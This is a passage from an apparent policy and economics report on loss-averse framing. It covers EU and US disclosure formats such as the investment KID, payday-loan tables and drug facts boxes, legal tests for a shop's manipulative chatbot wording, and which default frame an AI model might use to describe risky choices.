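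The shop would face more legal risk if its model was in effect detecting poverty. A person who can't afford a $100 bill has good reason to fear one, so a model that looks for people who react strongly to a possible loss might select many who are in financial trouble. If the shop knew this and kept targeting them, Article 5(1)(b) would be easier to invoke, though the harm would still have to be significant.

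Under the UCPD, a case could depend on whether the regulator considers the average visitor or the average member of a particular group. The directive allows the second approach if a company directs a practice at that group. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, the loss wording seemed to raise spending only among visitors predicted to be more loss-averse, so a regulator who considered only the average visitor would find nothing wrong. The shop might argue that "people our model considers loss-averse" isn't a recognizable group, but the shop itself defined that group and treated its members differently.

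These customers would be harder to call vulnerable, since loss aversion is closer to the norm than to an infirmity. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) better explain what is wrong with targeting them by tracing manipulative design to business incentives and to companies' advantages in power and information. On that view, the problem is that the shop uses its knowledge of how the customer is likely to react without her knowing.

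Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that Article 12 omits this ban.

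### What would a regulator have to prove?

The shop's own records would be the best evidence. They could show which sentences it tested, how many plans each one sold and who saw which version. If the shop picked the loss frame because it sold the most plans, the same test would show both the shop's purpose and the frame's effect. Without these records, a regulator could show people one of the sentences at random and compare their choices, though an experiment with imaginary purchases would be less convincing.

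The AI Act and the UCPD both refer to a decision that a person would not otherwise have made, so a regulator has to define "otherwise" as well as prove that the frame changed people's choices. Suppose 60% of customers buy the plan when they read about the chance of losing $100, and 40% buy it when they read about the chance of paying nothing. This difference shows that wording matters, but not which group made the better decision, so the shop could argue that the second sentence put people off a useful product.

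A regulator could use a description that gives both chances as the baseline. If 50% of customers bought the plan after reading that description, the loss frame would have added 10 percentage points. The shop could object that this description is also a frame. Where the law already prescribes a format, a regulator could use that format instead, but most chatbot conversations have no prescribed format.

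If customers who read the loss frame cancelled their plans more often once they saw both chances, the regulator could argue that their regret showed they had not made an informed decision. But a lack of regret would not show that the shop had done nothing wrong. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the people whom chatbots steered toward sponsored books were about as likely as anyone else to keep them.

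## Have required disclosure formats made descriptions neutral?

Lawmakers sometimes take the choice of frame away from sellers by deciding beforehand which figures customers must see and how companies must present them. This differs from judging afterwards whether a company's description misled or manipulated anyone. A company selling a fund then can't show only the figures that make it look good, and customers can compare the fund with a rival's. But somebody still has to choose the figures, and a regulator's description can influence people as much as a seller's.

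### Three pages for every investment

Since 2018, companies that sell packaged investments to ordinary people in the EU have had to provide a key information document (KID) of no more than three pages. Packaged investments include structured products and insurance policies with an investment component. Since 2023, the rule has also covered most ordinary funds.

Each document gives a risk score from 1 to 7. For most funds, the score depends on volatility, or how much the price moves. A fund with annual volatility between 5% and 12% scores 3, while one between 30% and 80% scores 6, so two funds with the same score can carry very different risks. Volatility also treats large gains and large losses alike, but a loss-averse investor cares more about losses. A broad share fund with a volatility of 15% scores 4, which the document has to describe as "medium" risk. Someone who has only ever had a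 savings account might disagree with that description.

The document then shows what might happen to a fixed sum, usually €10,000. The first row gives the guaranteed minimum, if there is one, and the next four cover stress, unfavorable, moderate and favorable scenarios. Each of these four rows gives the amount the investor might get back after costs and the average yearly return.

In this format, the $110/$100 bet would appear as a $100 investment that might pay back nothing or $210. Those amounts match the frame in which the person counts the $100 as already spent. The returns would be −100% and +110%, measured relative to the money she put in. The table therefore shows her two frames, but it has no row for keeping her money.

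### When the bad scenario was a profit

Under the original rules, companies estimated the scenarios for most funds from the previous five years of returns. The moderate scenario was the estimated median, and the unfavorable and favorable ones were the 10th and 90th percentiles. In 2018, the previous five years had been very good for shares.

Suppose a fund had grown by 12% a year in that period, with a volatility of 12%. Before costs, the formula would project €10,000 growing to about €17,000 after another five years in the moderate scenario and about €12,000 in the unfavorable one, so an investor would have seen a 20% profit presented as a bad result. In January 2018, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that the scenarios for a minority of products might look too optimistic and mislead people. After leaving the EU, the UK dropped the scenarios and required firms to describe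 in words what affects a product's performance.

Since January 2023, the EU has required companies to calculate the same scenarios differently. For a fund with a recommended holding period of five years, the company now looks back over ten years and calculates the result of every five-year period within them, starting a new one each month. The worst, median and best results become the unfavorable, moderate and favorable scenarios. This method uses more data and relies on actual results, but ten years contain only two five-year periods that don't overlap, so the roughly 60 periods provide less evidence for the median than 60 independent ones would. The label "unfavorable" also changed meaning, from a result that one investor in ten would fall below to the worst result in recent history.

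### How a scenario can become an expectation

Suppose an investor reads that €10,000 might become €8,600, €12,800 or €16,500 in five years, and ends up with €11,500. The table shows how she would value that result from three reference points if value is linear in both gains and losses, and a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain (λ = 2).

| Reference point | How €11,500 looks | Value |
|---|---|---|
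| Sum invested, €10,000 | Gain of €1,500 | 1,500 |
| Moderate scenario, €12,800 | Loss of €1,300 | −2,600 |
| Unfavorable scenario, €8,600 | Gain of €2,900 | 2,900 |

If the moderate figure is an accurate median, an investor who expects to get it has a 50% chance of getting less, and a higher chance if the estimate is too high. The word "moderate" doesn't convey this risk because it sounds cautious.

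It is less certain whether investors adopt the moderate figure. In the studies of the Bonn students and the ski jumpers, a number seemed to matter when it was relevant and easy to see, as the moderate figure is. But many investors may never read the document, or may remember only what they paid. If the figure were removed, as it was in the UK, they would still form expectations, perhaps from an advertisement or a chatbot.

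### Hiding the monthly returns

Better evidence that a required format changes behavior comes from Israel, where a regulator prohibited retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than 12 months. The rule changed what savers saw, but they could still find the same information elsewhere. In *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (2017), the economist Maya Shaton studied the rule's effect using a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

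After the ban, the flow of money between funds depended less on the previous month's returns. Savers also traded less and moved more of their money into riskier funds. Shaton's results fit both the idea that people react to the information they are shown and the idea that loss-averse people take more risk when they check their returns less often.

Two plays of the $110/$100 bet illustrate the second explanation. For a person with λ = 2 who judges each play separately from her current wealth, each is worth −45, so the pair is worth −90. If she looks only at the combined result, she has a 25% chance of winning $220, a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 25% chance of losing $200, which is worth −40 to her. She still declines, but the pair looks less than half as bad because a win on one play can offset a loss on the other before she counts the loss double.

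Yearly returns have the same effect, because a saver who sees only yearly figures sees fewer losses. If returns follow a normal distribution and don't depend on one another, a fund with an average return of 6% a year and a volatility of 14% loses money in about 45% of months but only a third of years.

The regulator's rule was therefore not neutral. It led people to take more risk, which is probably good for a 30-year-old, because riskier funds tend to earn more over long periods. It is much less clearly good for someone retiring next year. The argument that a 12-month minimum is closer to the period that matters to most savers would also support showing ten-year or thirty-year returns.

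### What debt costs in dollars

In the United States, payday lenders make small loans that borrowers are supposed to repay from their next paycheck, though many renew them repeatedly. Federal law already required lenders to state the fee and the annual percentage rate. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested whether presenting these costs differently would change how much people borrowed. They worked with a national chain of lenders and randomly varied the information borrowers received with their cash.

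One version added up the fees on a $300 loan and compared them with the interest on a credit card.

| Time until repayment | Payday loan | Credit card at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $45 | $2.50 |
| 1 month | $90 | $5 |
| 2 months | $180 | $10 |
| 3 months | $270 | $15 |

Over the next four months, this table reduced borrowing by about a tenth. A version that compared annual percentage rates had a weaker effect. The rate and the two-week fee contain nearly everything a borrower needs to work out the other rows, but few people are likely to do that at the counter.

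The table is also a frame, because it assumes that the borrower might renew the loan for three months. That warning is realistic for many people but not for someone who will repay on Friday. The comparison with a credit card helps only people who can get one. Bertrand and Morse measured how much people borrowed, not whether they were better off. A person who skipped the loan and then paid a large overdraft charge would still count toward the reduction in borrowing.

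In 2012, Texas began requiring lenders to give customers a similar disclosure. Jialan Wang and Kathleen Burke found that loan volume fell by about 12% in the first six months. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Texas did not randomize the change. Still, the similar result suggests that the effect can occur outside a trial.

### A target on the credit card bill

A similar idea had much less effect with credit cards. Since 2010, most American credit card bills have had to show how long minimum payments would take to clear the balance, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. For a balance of $3,000 at 18%, the 36-month payment is about $108.

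*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the disclosure raised the share of account holders paying the 36-month amount by only about half a percentage point. *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards* (Benjamin Keys and Jialan Wang, 2019) found that people adopted the suggested payment on fewer than 1% of accounts. Many people pay automatically or online and might never have looked at the table. Those who did look might not have been able to afford more.

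Hal Hershfield and Neal Roese found in experiments that showing both payment plans could lower the amount people chose to pay, because some took the three-year payment as the appropriate one. Someone who could have cleared the $3,000 in a year might see $108 and feel she was already doing well. Congress chose 36 months to encourage people who were paying the minimum, but people who would otherwise have paid more can also treat it as a goal.

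### Drug facts and survival rates

Medical formats have produced larger effects, at least in trials. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed a drug facts box, a table that compares how often benefits and side effects occurred in people who took a drug and in people who took a placebo or another drug. They and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomized trials, reported in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). Participants read real drug advertisements, and for some of them the box replaced the page of small print that normally accompanied the ad.

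In one trial, people read about two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. Of those who saw the box, 70% knew this, compared with 8% of those who saw the small print. Asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group and 31% of the small-print group chose the better one. In the other trial, 72% of those who saw the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of those who didn't. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more.

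Much of this improvement came from giving people facts that the small print hid or left out, so it is weak evidence about equivalence framing. Suppose 3% of people have a heart attack on a placebo and 2% on a drug. An advertiser could write that the drug cuts the risk by a third. The box would give both percentages, so a reader could see that the difference is one person in a hundred. But a box that counts heart attacks still uses a negative frame. It could instead report that 97% and 98% of people avoided one, which makes the same difference look trivial. The placebo column also sets a reference point that suits someone deciding whether to start a drug better than someone deciding whether to stop.

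Unlike the KID, the box has not become a requirement. In 2010, Congress told the US government to consider adding such summaries to drug labels and advertisements, and the Food and Drug Administration concluded that it needed more research.

A standard for patient decision aids addresses equivalence framing. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that help patients choose between treatments. In 2006, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a group of researchers and clinicians, published a checklist for developers. Its criteria include using both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates, and comparing options over the same period and with the same denominator. Following the checklist is generally voluntary, though Washington State certifies decision aids using criteria based on it.

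Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 studies of decision aids for Cochrane in 2024 and found that patients who used them knew more about their options and had more accurate views of the risks. The aids differed from ordinary care in many ways at once, so the review can't show how much stating rates both ways contributed. Measuring that would require separate experiments.

### Who chooses the frame?

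The formats in these cases reflect what their designers wanted people to do. Israel's regulator gave savers fewer reasons to react to a bad month, and Congress wanted people to clear their debts. *Kapitalmärkte*, a report in the German newspaper *Ostfriesen-Zeitung*, explains that the EU wants citizens to move savings out of bank accounts and into investments that could finance defense, infrastructure and environmental protection. The European Commission puts their bank savings at about €10 trillion. An optimistic moderate scenario in the KID serves the EU's aim, even if nobody chose it for that reason. A government's aims are at least open to public debate, unlike a shop's reasons for picking a sentence.

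The latest reform shows that this choice can be political. On November 12, 2026, the European Parliament adopted new rules for the KID but rejected a companion directive on investor protection by 300 votes to 286. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the directive is now with the Council, which represents the member states.

Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, attributes the rejection to lobbying by fund managers. Their association, EFAMA, had urged MEPs to vote no, arguing in its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* that the package would add complexity and legal uncertainty. But lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because *Ostfriesen-Zeitung* reports that most of the opposition came from the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, said the rules would have overloaded consumers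 with details about costs and products. He also objected that they didn't ban commissions.

The adopted rules add a section called "Product at a glance". According to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm's guide to the package, it will cover:

- the type of product and its risk score
- its total costs
- the recommended holding period
- whether it includes insurance

The document must still fit on three pages. It can include past performance where meaningful, along with scenarios based on realistic data and plausible assumptions. Companies will be able to present an electronic version in layers, as long as investors can always open the whole document. The first layer will have a lot of influence because some people will read nothing else. Linklaters expects most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029, so the 2023 scenarios will remain in use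 for some time.

The rejected directive would have ended a different required frame, the notice a manager must send when a client's portfolio loses 10% of its value. Linklaters explains that lawmakers planned to drop the notice because it may cause panic selling. A true message can evidently be harmful if it arrives just as a loss feels worst, but a client who needs the money next month has good reason to want the notice. It will stay unless the Council and Parliament revive the change.

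### The British alternative

The UK is moving toward giving firms more freedom. Its new rules for "consumer composite investments" replace the KID, which critics widely regarded as too complex, according to *The FCA’s final rules for the UK’s Consumer Composite Investments (CCI) regime* (2026). The FCA's *PS25/20* (2025) scheduled the legislation to start on April 6, 2026, and the regime comes fully into force on June 8, 2027.

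The law firm CMS explains that the rules standardize core measures but leave their form and presentation to firms. Another law firm, Burness Paull, adds that the FCA has removed the prescribed templates and expects firms to use careful judgment and document it. A British firm could therefore write a clearer explanation than the EU template allows. It could also test ten versions and keep the one that sells the most. The FCA might discover this if it reads the records the firm has to keep.

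From June 2027, similar funds will be on sale under a fixed template in the EU and a flexible one in the UK. Comparing investors in the two places would be a poor test of the templates, because tax rules and markets also differ. A British firm could learn more by randomly assigning its customers to see either its own design or the old KID, then testing what they understood.

### How firms adapt

A fixed format limits what a firm can say, but the firm can still change its product to suit the format. Workers in Mexico had to choose among pension funds that charged two kinds of fee, one on new contributions and one on savings. In 2005, the government introduced an official index that combined the two fees. Fabián Duarte and Justine Hastings, in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (2012), found that workers began to respond to the index and firms then adjusted their fees to score well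 on it. But the right way to combine the fees depends on a worker's pay and existing savings, so the index misstated what many workers would pay.

In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, too, which of the two funds was cheaper depended on how much a person invested. A document showing total costs for an investment of 100 units would make it harder for advisers to promote a fund by mentioning only its lower fee. But it would also make one fund look better to everybody, including the small investors for whom the other was cheaper. The KID's usual example investment of €10,000 could mislead small investors in the same way if a product has fixed charges. According to Linklaters, EU negotiators discussed letting investors change the amount and the holding period in the electronic document, but left this out of the final text.

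A standard amount makes products easier to compare and harder for a seller to misrepresent. A personal amount would be more useful to the individual investor but would give the seller more room to choose flattering assumptions. The EU has chosen comparability and may extend it with a tool that covers products across the EU. A joint statement in the Council of the EU's *Retail Investment Regulation (PRIIPs)* describes the coverage of existing national tools as apparently insufficient. Linklaters reports that the Commission has until the end of 2030 to assess whether an EU-wide tool is feasible.

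### Can a format work in a conversation?

A user who asks a chatbot about a fund is unlikely to want a three-page reply. If she asks how much she will probably earn, the chatbot may quote only the moderate scenario. The figure would be official and correct, but she would be more likely to treat it as a forecast than if she had seen it between a worse result and a better one. The new KID has to be machine-readable, which should help assistants find the right numbers, but this requirement doesn't determine which ones they repeat or how they describe the results.

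A regulator could require the chatbot to display the official table unchanged before discussing it. This would preserve the comparison, but the user might care more about what the chatbot said next. It could still recommend a fund directly below a balanced table, and advisers in the fund experiment did better when they gave a clear recommendation.

Unlike the KID, an assistant can ask how much the user plans to invest and for how long, then calculate the costs for her. It could use the official table to compare products and her own figures to work out how each would affect her, as long as it made clear which was which.

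Rules about content are easier to apply in conversation than templates are. The decision aid rule calls for giving both rates, which a developer can do in a leaflet or a video and an assistant could do in a single sentence. For many decisions, though, no authority has prescribed any figures. When the worker with two job offers asks whether $55,000 is good pay, no official form lists the salary she should compare it with.

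## Which frame should an assistant use by default?

A default frame is the description an assistant uses when the user has asked for no particular one. If the law prescribes a format, the assistant can start from that, but for most decisions its developer has to choose. A good default should do well on five tests:

- Accuracy: the user ends up with a correct picture of the outcomes and their chances.
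- Resistance to exploitation: a company can't easily bend the frame to sell more.
- Respect for the user's own view: the frame doesn't replace her concerns with someone else's.
- Ease of understanding: she can take it in quickly.
- Feasibility: it works even if the assistant knows little about her.

These tests conflict because an assistant has to know a user's concerns to describe options in a way that fits them, and a company that knows those concerns can also exploit them.

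### Six ways to describe the bet

Suppose the person considering the $110/$100 bet has $5,000.

| Candidate | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Changes from the status quo | "Compared with declining, you would be $110 better off or $100 worse off." |
| Final outcomes | "You would have $5,110 or $4,900, or $5,000 if you decline." |
| Gains and losses side by side | "You have a 50% chance of winning $110 and a 50% chance of losing $100." |
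| The user's own goal | "You need $4,950 for rent. You would have enough if you win or decline, but not if you lose." |
| Randomized wording | One of the descriptions above, picked by chance |
| Several frames, then a question | Two or more descriptions, and a question if she would accept under one and decline under another |

Describing options as changes from the status quo takes few words and requires knowing only what happens if the user does nothing. But somebody else may have set the status quo. If a shop adds a $55 repair plan to every basket, the assistant would describe removing it as losing cover, even to a customer who never asked for the plan. Doing nothing can also change a person's situation. A patient who refuses treatment for a growing tumor doesn't keep the health she has today, so the assistant has to describe what will probably happen without treatment.

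Describing options by their final outcomes avoids naming a reference point, but an assistant rarely knows how much money a user has. Large totals also make small costs look trivial, which helps the seller. For example, a customer with $5,000 who buys the $55 repair plan has $4,945 left. This frame works better when the options are already stated as totals, as salaries are.

For the bet, presenting gains and losses side by side is almost the same as describing changes from the status quo, because any full description gives both amounts. Presenting both matters more when a speaker could give one figure and leave the listener to work out the other, as with survival and death rates. An assistant that presents both can still add that she should think of the $100 as already spent.

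The user's own stated goal is the best guide to what she cares about. In the table, the rent matters more than anything else about the bet. But she may have taken that goal from an advertisement or from a leading question by the assistant. Describing options only by whether they meet her goal can also hide differences that matter to her. Winning and declining both cover the rent, but winning also leaves her $110 richer.

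Randomizing the wording requires no knowledge of the user and favors nobody's interests, but if her decision depends on the wording, chance has in effect decided for her. Randomizing is more useful for research, or for deciding which of two rates comes first in a sentence.

### Should the reference point be low?

Most of these candidates suggest a reference point, so it would help to know which reference points are good for people. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, model a person who divides her money between one good and everything else. She chooses the amounts x and y that maximize

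u(x) + y + v(x, r).

Here u(x) + y is what her purchases are worth in themselves, r is her reference point for the good, and v is her reaction to getting more or less than r. Economists disagree about whether that reaction should count toward her welfare. Reck and Seibold therefore measure welfare as

u(x) + y + πv(x, r),

where π is 1 if loss aversion is a real preference and 0 if it is a bias.

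Under simple loss aversion, v is zero when she gets at least r and negative when she gets less. Suppose she has $10 and can buy mobile data at 10 cents a gigabyte. With numbers from an example by Naik and Reck, she would buy 10 gigabytes if comparisons didn't affect her. Economists call this amount her intrinsic optimum.

If a customer's reference point is 20 gigabytes, she buys 15 to reduce the shortfall. If loss aversion is a bias, she has bought 5 gigabytes too many. If it is a real preference, 15 is the right amount for her, but she still feels the lack of the other 5. Lowering her reference point to 10 avoids both problems, because she then buys 10 and doesn't feel short of data.

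Reck and Seibold prove that under simple loss aversion, lowering the reference point never reduces welfare, whichever view is right. π affects only how much she benefits. In the example, lowering it below 10 gigabytes makes no further difference. But if she also enjoys exceeding her reference point, and that enjoyment counts, her welfare keeps rising as the reference point falls, so the lowest possible one is best.

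Their main application is retirement in Germany, where many people stop working exactly at the official "normal" age even when they have no financial reason to. A worker who sees 65 as normal regards another year at work as a loss of leisure. Raising the normal age to 66 lowers the amount of leisure she takes for granted. In slides on the same research, Reck and Seibold (2025) estimate that this change would be worth about €1,300 to the average worker if loss aversion is a bias and €2,400 if it is a real preference.

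Those figures assume pensions stay the same. In a more realistic version, the government also cuts pensions for people who retire before the new age, and the average worker loses about €2,400 if loss aversion is a bias or €1,300 if it is a preference. A company could do something similar by lowering its customers' expectations and then charging them more.

### When a lower reference point does harm

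The result can fail if people are loss-averse about more than one thing. Someone who buys more data has less money left, so a person with a low reference point for data can have a high one for money. The table shows what the person in the example would buy if the cost of her reference amount of data and her reference savings always add up to $10. For instance, if her reference point for data is 3 gigabytes, her reference point for savings is $9.70.

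| Reference point for data | Buys if loss-averse about data only | Buys if loss-averse about data and money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 15 GB | 15 GB |
| 10 GB | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| 3 GB | 10 GB | 6.7 GB |

In the bottom right cell, she buys too little because spending feels like a loss. Reck and Seibold find the same limit for retirement. If workers care enough about losing income, raising the normal retirement age past some point makes them worse off. The published version, Reck and Seibold (2026), reports benefits only for small ("local") increases.

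The argument for a lower reference point can also fail if people undervalue gains instead of overweighting losses. In that case, a higher reference point is better for them. Both patterns produce the same kink at the reference point and can lead to the same choices, so an assistant that had only a record of a user's choices could not tell them apart. Reck and Seibold think loss aversion is more likely, based on psychological and neurological evidence.

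The model also leaves out risk, and the slides list uncertainty as an open question. The $110/$100 bet shows why this matters. The next table gives the value of the person's choice from each reference point under simple loss aversion, which subtracts an extra dollar for each dollar below the reference point.

| Reference point | Choice | Value if loss aversion is a bias | Value if it is a real preference |
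|---|---|---|---|
| W − 100 | Bet | 5 | 5 |
| W | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| W + 110 | Bet | 5 | −100 |

Lowering her reference point from W to W − 100 helps on both views. She takes a bet that gains $5 on average, and losing the $100 doesn't feel like a loss. But lowering it from W + 110 to W makes her worse off if loss aversion is a bias, because she stops taking a favorable bet. With risky choices, whether a lower reference point helps can therefore depend on whether loss aversion is a bias, which is the question Reck and Seibold's result was supposed to avoid.

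### Matching the reference point to the best choice

For Naik and Reck, the best reference point is the intrinsic optimum, 10 gigabytes in the example, whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference and even when people are loss-averse about both goods. If the person expects to have 10 gigabytes and $9, she chooses exactly that. Leaving aside feelings of gain and loss, this choice is worth the most to her, and she feels no loss in either data or money. An adviser who knows her optimum therefore doesn't need to know which frame is normative.

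Extreme reference points don't have this advantage. If losses matter less and less as they grow, a person who expects 100 gigabytes may give up on getting close to that and buy a sensible amount. An adviser who thinks loss aversion is a bias might welcome that. But if the loss is real, the buyer is worse off because she feels deprived of some 90 gigabytes.

The result also depends on the outcome being certain. In money alone, taking the $110/$100 bet is the best choice, so matching her reference point to the optimum would mean getting her to expect to bet. She could still lose $100 after hoping to win $110. With the numbers used earlier for Kőszegi and Rabin's model, expecting to bet and then betting is worth 5 if her gain–loss feelings don't count and −47.5 if they do. Expecting to decline and then declining is worth 0 either way, so which expectation is better depends on whether those feelings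 count.

A larger problem is that the assistant doesn't know which option is best for the user. If it knew a user needed 10 gigabytes, it could recommend 10 gigabytes. Naik and Reck study this problem for default options, such as automatic pension contributions. A planner who doesn't know what someone would choose can set the default at a best guess, or make it so unsuitable that nearly everybody makes their own choice. Forcing a choice is better if the trouble of opting out shouldn't count as making people worse off. If the planner is seriously unsure about that, the best guess is safer. Naik and Reck expect reference points to work in much the same way, though their proof covers only defaults.

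An assistant's best guess would usually be what suits the average user, which could be a poor reference point for anyone unusual. Naik and Reck also assume their planner can set the reference point anywhere, which they call "likely unrealistic". An assistant can suggest a reference point, but the user may keep her own.

Lowering a reference point may also require misleading people. An assistant can sometimes do it truthfully, such as by telling a worker that her field pays less than the $62,000 a recruiter led her to expect. But to lower her reference point for the $110/$100 bet, it would have to encourage her to treat $100 as gone when she can keep it by declining. Reck and Seibold note that people might not take an extremely high retirement age seriously, and deliberately low forecasts would lose credibility in the same way.

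### Does showing both sides help?

If an assistant can't find the best reference point, it might at least avoid using only one frame. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 404 first-year medical students in China. The students read about a cancer that could be treated with surgery or radiation therapy. Half of patients died during surgery, but 40% were alive after five years. Nobody died during radiation therapy, but only 20% were alive after five years. Some students chose for themselves and others advised an imaginary patient. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (certain of radiation) to 6 (certain of surgery).

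| Figures shown | Choosing for themselves | Advising a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| Both survivors and deaths | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Deaths | 2.28 | 2.16 |

Among students choosing for themselves, the differences could be due to chance, but among those advising a patient, surgery was clearly less popular when they saw only death figures than when they saw survival figures or both. Showing both gave results much closer to those for survival figures alone than to those for death figures alone.

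Two older studies found the same pattern. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to choose preventive surgery than people who saw survival curves or both kinds. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1989 study by O'Connor, in which a more effective but more toxic treatment looked worse to people who read only about deaths than to people who read about survival or about both.

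Two-sided wording therefore doesn't lead to choices halfway between those made with the two one-sided versions. A hospital that wanted more patients to choose surgery could add death rates to its survival rates with little effect on their choices. This doesn't make the two-sided version misleading, since a well-informed choice need not lie halfway between two partly informed ones. The wording in Peng and colleagues' experiment may also explain some of the pattern. In the death version, surgery killed 50 patients and 10 of the 50 survivors died later, so readers had to work out that 40 were still alive, a number that the other two versions included.

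Adding a second figure seems to cause readers little difficulty. In one of the studies that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, people understood graphs at least as well when the labels gave both the number of patients affected and the number unaffected. Adding more figures can confuse people. Chao and colleagues described the benefit of chemotherapy to people in one of four formats, then in all four together. People who first saw the relative reduction in risk were more likely to favor chemotherapy. Once everyone had seen all four formats, their choices no longer differed significantly, but they were more confused than after seeing one. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ significantly.

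Other studies in the review found that people understood graphs better when they had less to process at once. For example, they were quicker and more accurate with two treatment options than with four. But van de Water and colleagues rated Chao's study and all three experiments comparing survival with death rates as low in quality, so the evidence that two-sided wording helps people is weak. Stating both probabilities also made language models more consistent in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but that is little evidence of how it affects people.

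More information of any kind might also weaken a frame. Chandramouli and Gernand let students open cards with details about a risky choice. Those who opened one card or none chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often under the gain wording than under the loss wording. Those who opened more showed no clear difference between the two wordings. But the students decided how much to read, and the careful ones may have been less sensitive to framing regardless of what they read.

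### Asking about a conflict

An assistant could also show the user that her answers depend on the frame and ask what she thinks of that. In the best test of this approach, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. For example, one format showed a gamble in two stages, and another combined the stages into a single set of probabilities.

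When a student's choices in two formats conflicted, the program showed both on one screen. The student could say whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both or to choose differently, and could change either choice, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Among them, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end.

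Students may have changed their answers because the question implied they should. To check, Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't just changing answers whenever they were prompted. But students felt no pressure to be more consistent when their choices already were, so this comparison can't rule out that they were trying to please the researchers.

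One kind of conflict, the closest to a shift in reference point, did not decline. Students chose between a safer and a riskier investment at age 50. One version showed only that choice, while the other also showed, in gray, what could have happened to their money but hadn't. Some students chose differently in the two versions and kept doing so after the program pointed it out. They may really care about what might have been. If so, an assistant that asks the person considering the $110/$100 bet about her conflicting answers might learn that she has two views of the $100, but not which one to follow.

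The procedure was also slow, taking returning students about 64 minutes the first time and 53 minutes the second. An assistant could ask about a single conflict in a few seconds, but the experiment doesn't show how well one question would work. It also didn't test gains against losses, since every investment paid a positive income, and it didn't measure whether people put off decisions after learning that their answers conflicted. Such delays could be a serious problem when waiting is harmful, as it can be for a patient.

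An assistant could instead ask the user to reword the options, for example by turning a survival rate into a death rate. This would show whether she understood the figures. None of the experiments above tried it. The closest, BIT's chatbot that encouraged people to reflect, did not clearly reduce bias.

Even when people revise a choice, it is hard to know which answer was the mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that a person could improve on: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way on a related problem where that behavior is clearly wrong. The methods identified different choices and implied different conclusions about people's real attitudes to risk. When a person's answers conflict, an assistant should therefore ask about the conflict without assuming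 that either the more cautious answer or the bolder one is the mistake.

### Comparing the candidates

All six candidates can be accurate, so the table covers the other four tests. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Candidate | Resists exploitation | Respects the user's view | Easy to understand | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes from the status quo | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
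| Final outcomes | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor, unless the options come with totals |
| Gains and losses side by side | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| The user's own goal | Poor, if others can suggest the goal | Good | Good | Fair |
| Randomized wording | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Several frames, then a question | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |

The best general default seems to combine the first and third rows. The assistant would give both the good and the bad outcome, with the chance of each, measured against what will happen if the user does nothing. For the bet, it would write, "You have a 50% chance of winning $110 and a 50% chance of losing $100. If you decline, you keep what you have." Her answer would then depend mostly on how much she minds losing.

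This default can still favor one option. For the worker with two job offers, the assistant would measure both from her current pay, which makes the sales job look better. Measuring them from the guaranteed $55,000 would favor the fixed salary. Here the assistant could just state the salaries, $55,000 for one job and $45,000 or $70,000 for the other, and let her choose what to compare them with.

Showing several frames and asking about conflicts is worth the extra length when a decision is important and hard to reverse, such as whether to have an operation. The ordinary default is enough for a minor purchase like headphones.

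### One default or personal settings?

A single default frame makes products easier to compare, because the assistant describes them all the same way, and outsiders can check whether it does. If everyone sees the same frame, a shop also can't describe options as losses only to the people most likely to react. If users could choose their own frames, a tester would have to work out whether two users got different descriptions because they asked for them or because the company wanted to influence them.

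People differ in what they want to hear. In one study that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, 43% of breast cancer patients preferred positive wording such as "chance of cure", 33% preferred negative wording such as "chance of relapse", and the rest had no preference. In another, 25 of 26 patients preferred positive framing and one wanted both. Requiring every patient to read both rates would go against what most of those 26 wanted.

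The frame a user prefers may not lead to better decisions. A patient may prefer survival rates because they are less frightening, and then accept an operation she would have refused after reading the death rate. Her choice of setting could also depend on how the assistant describes the settings. But she knows some things about her situation that the assistant can only guess, such as whether she could cope with losing $100.

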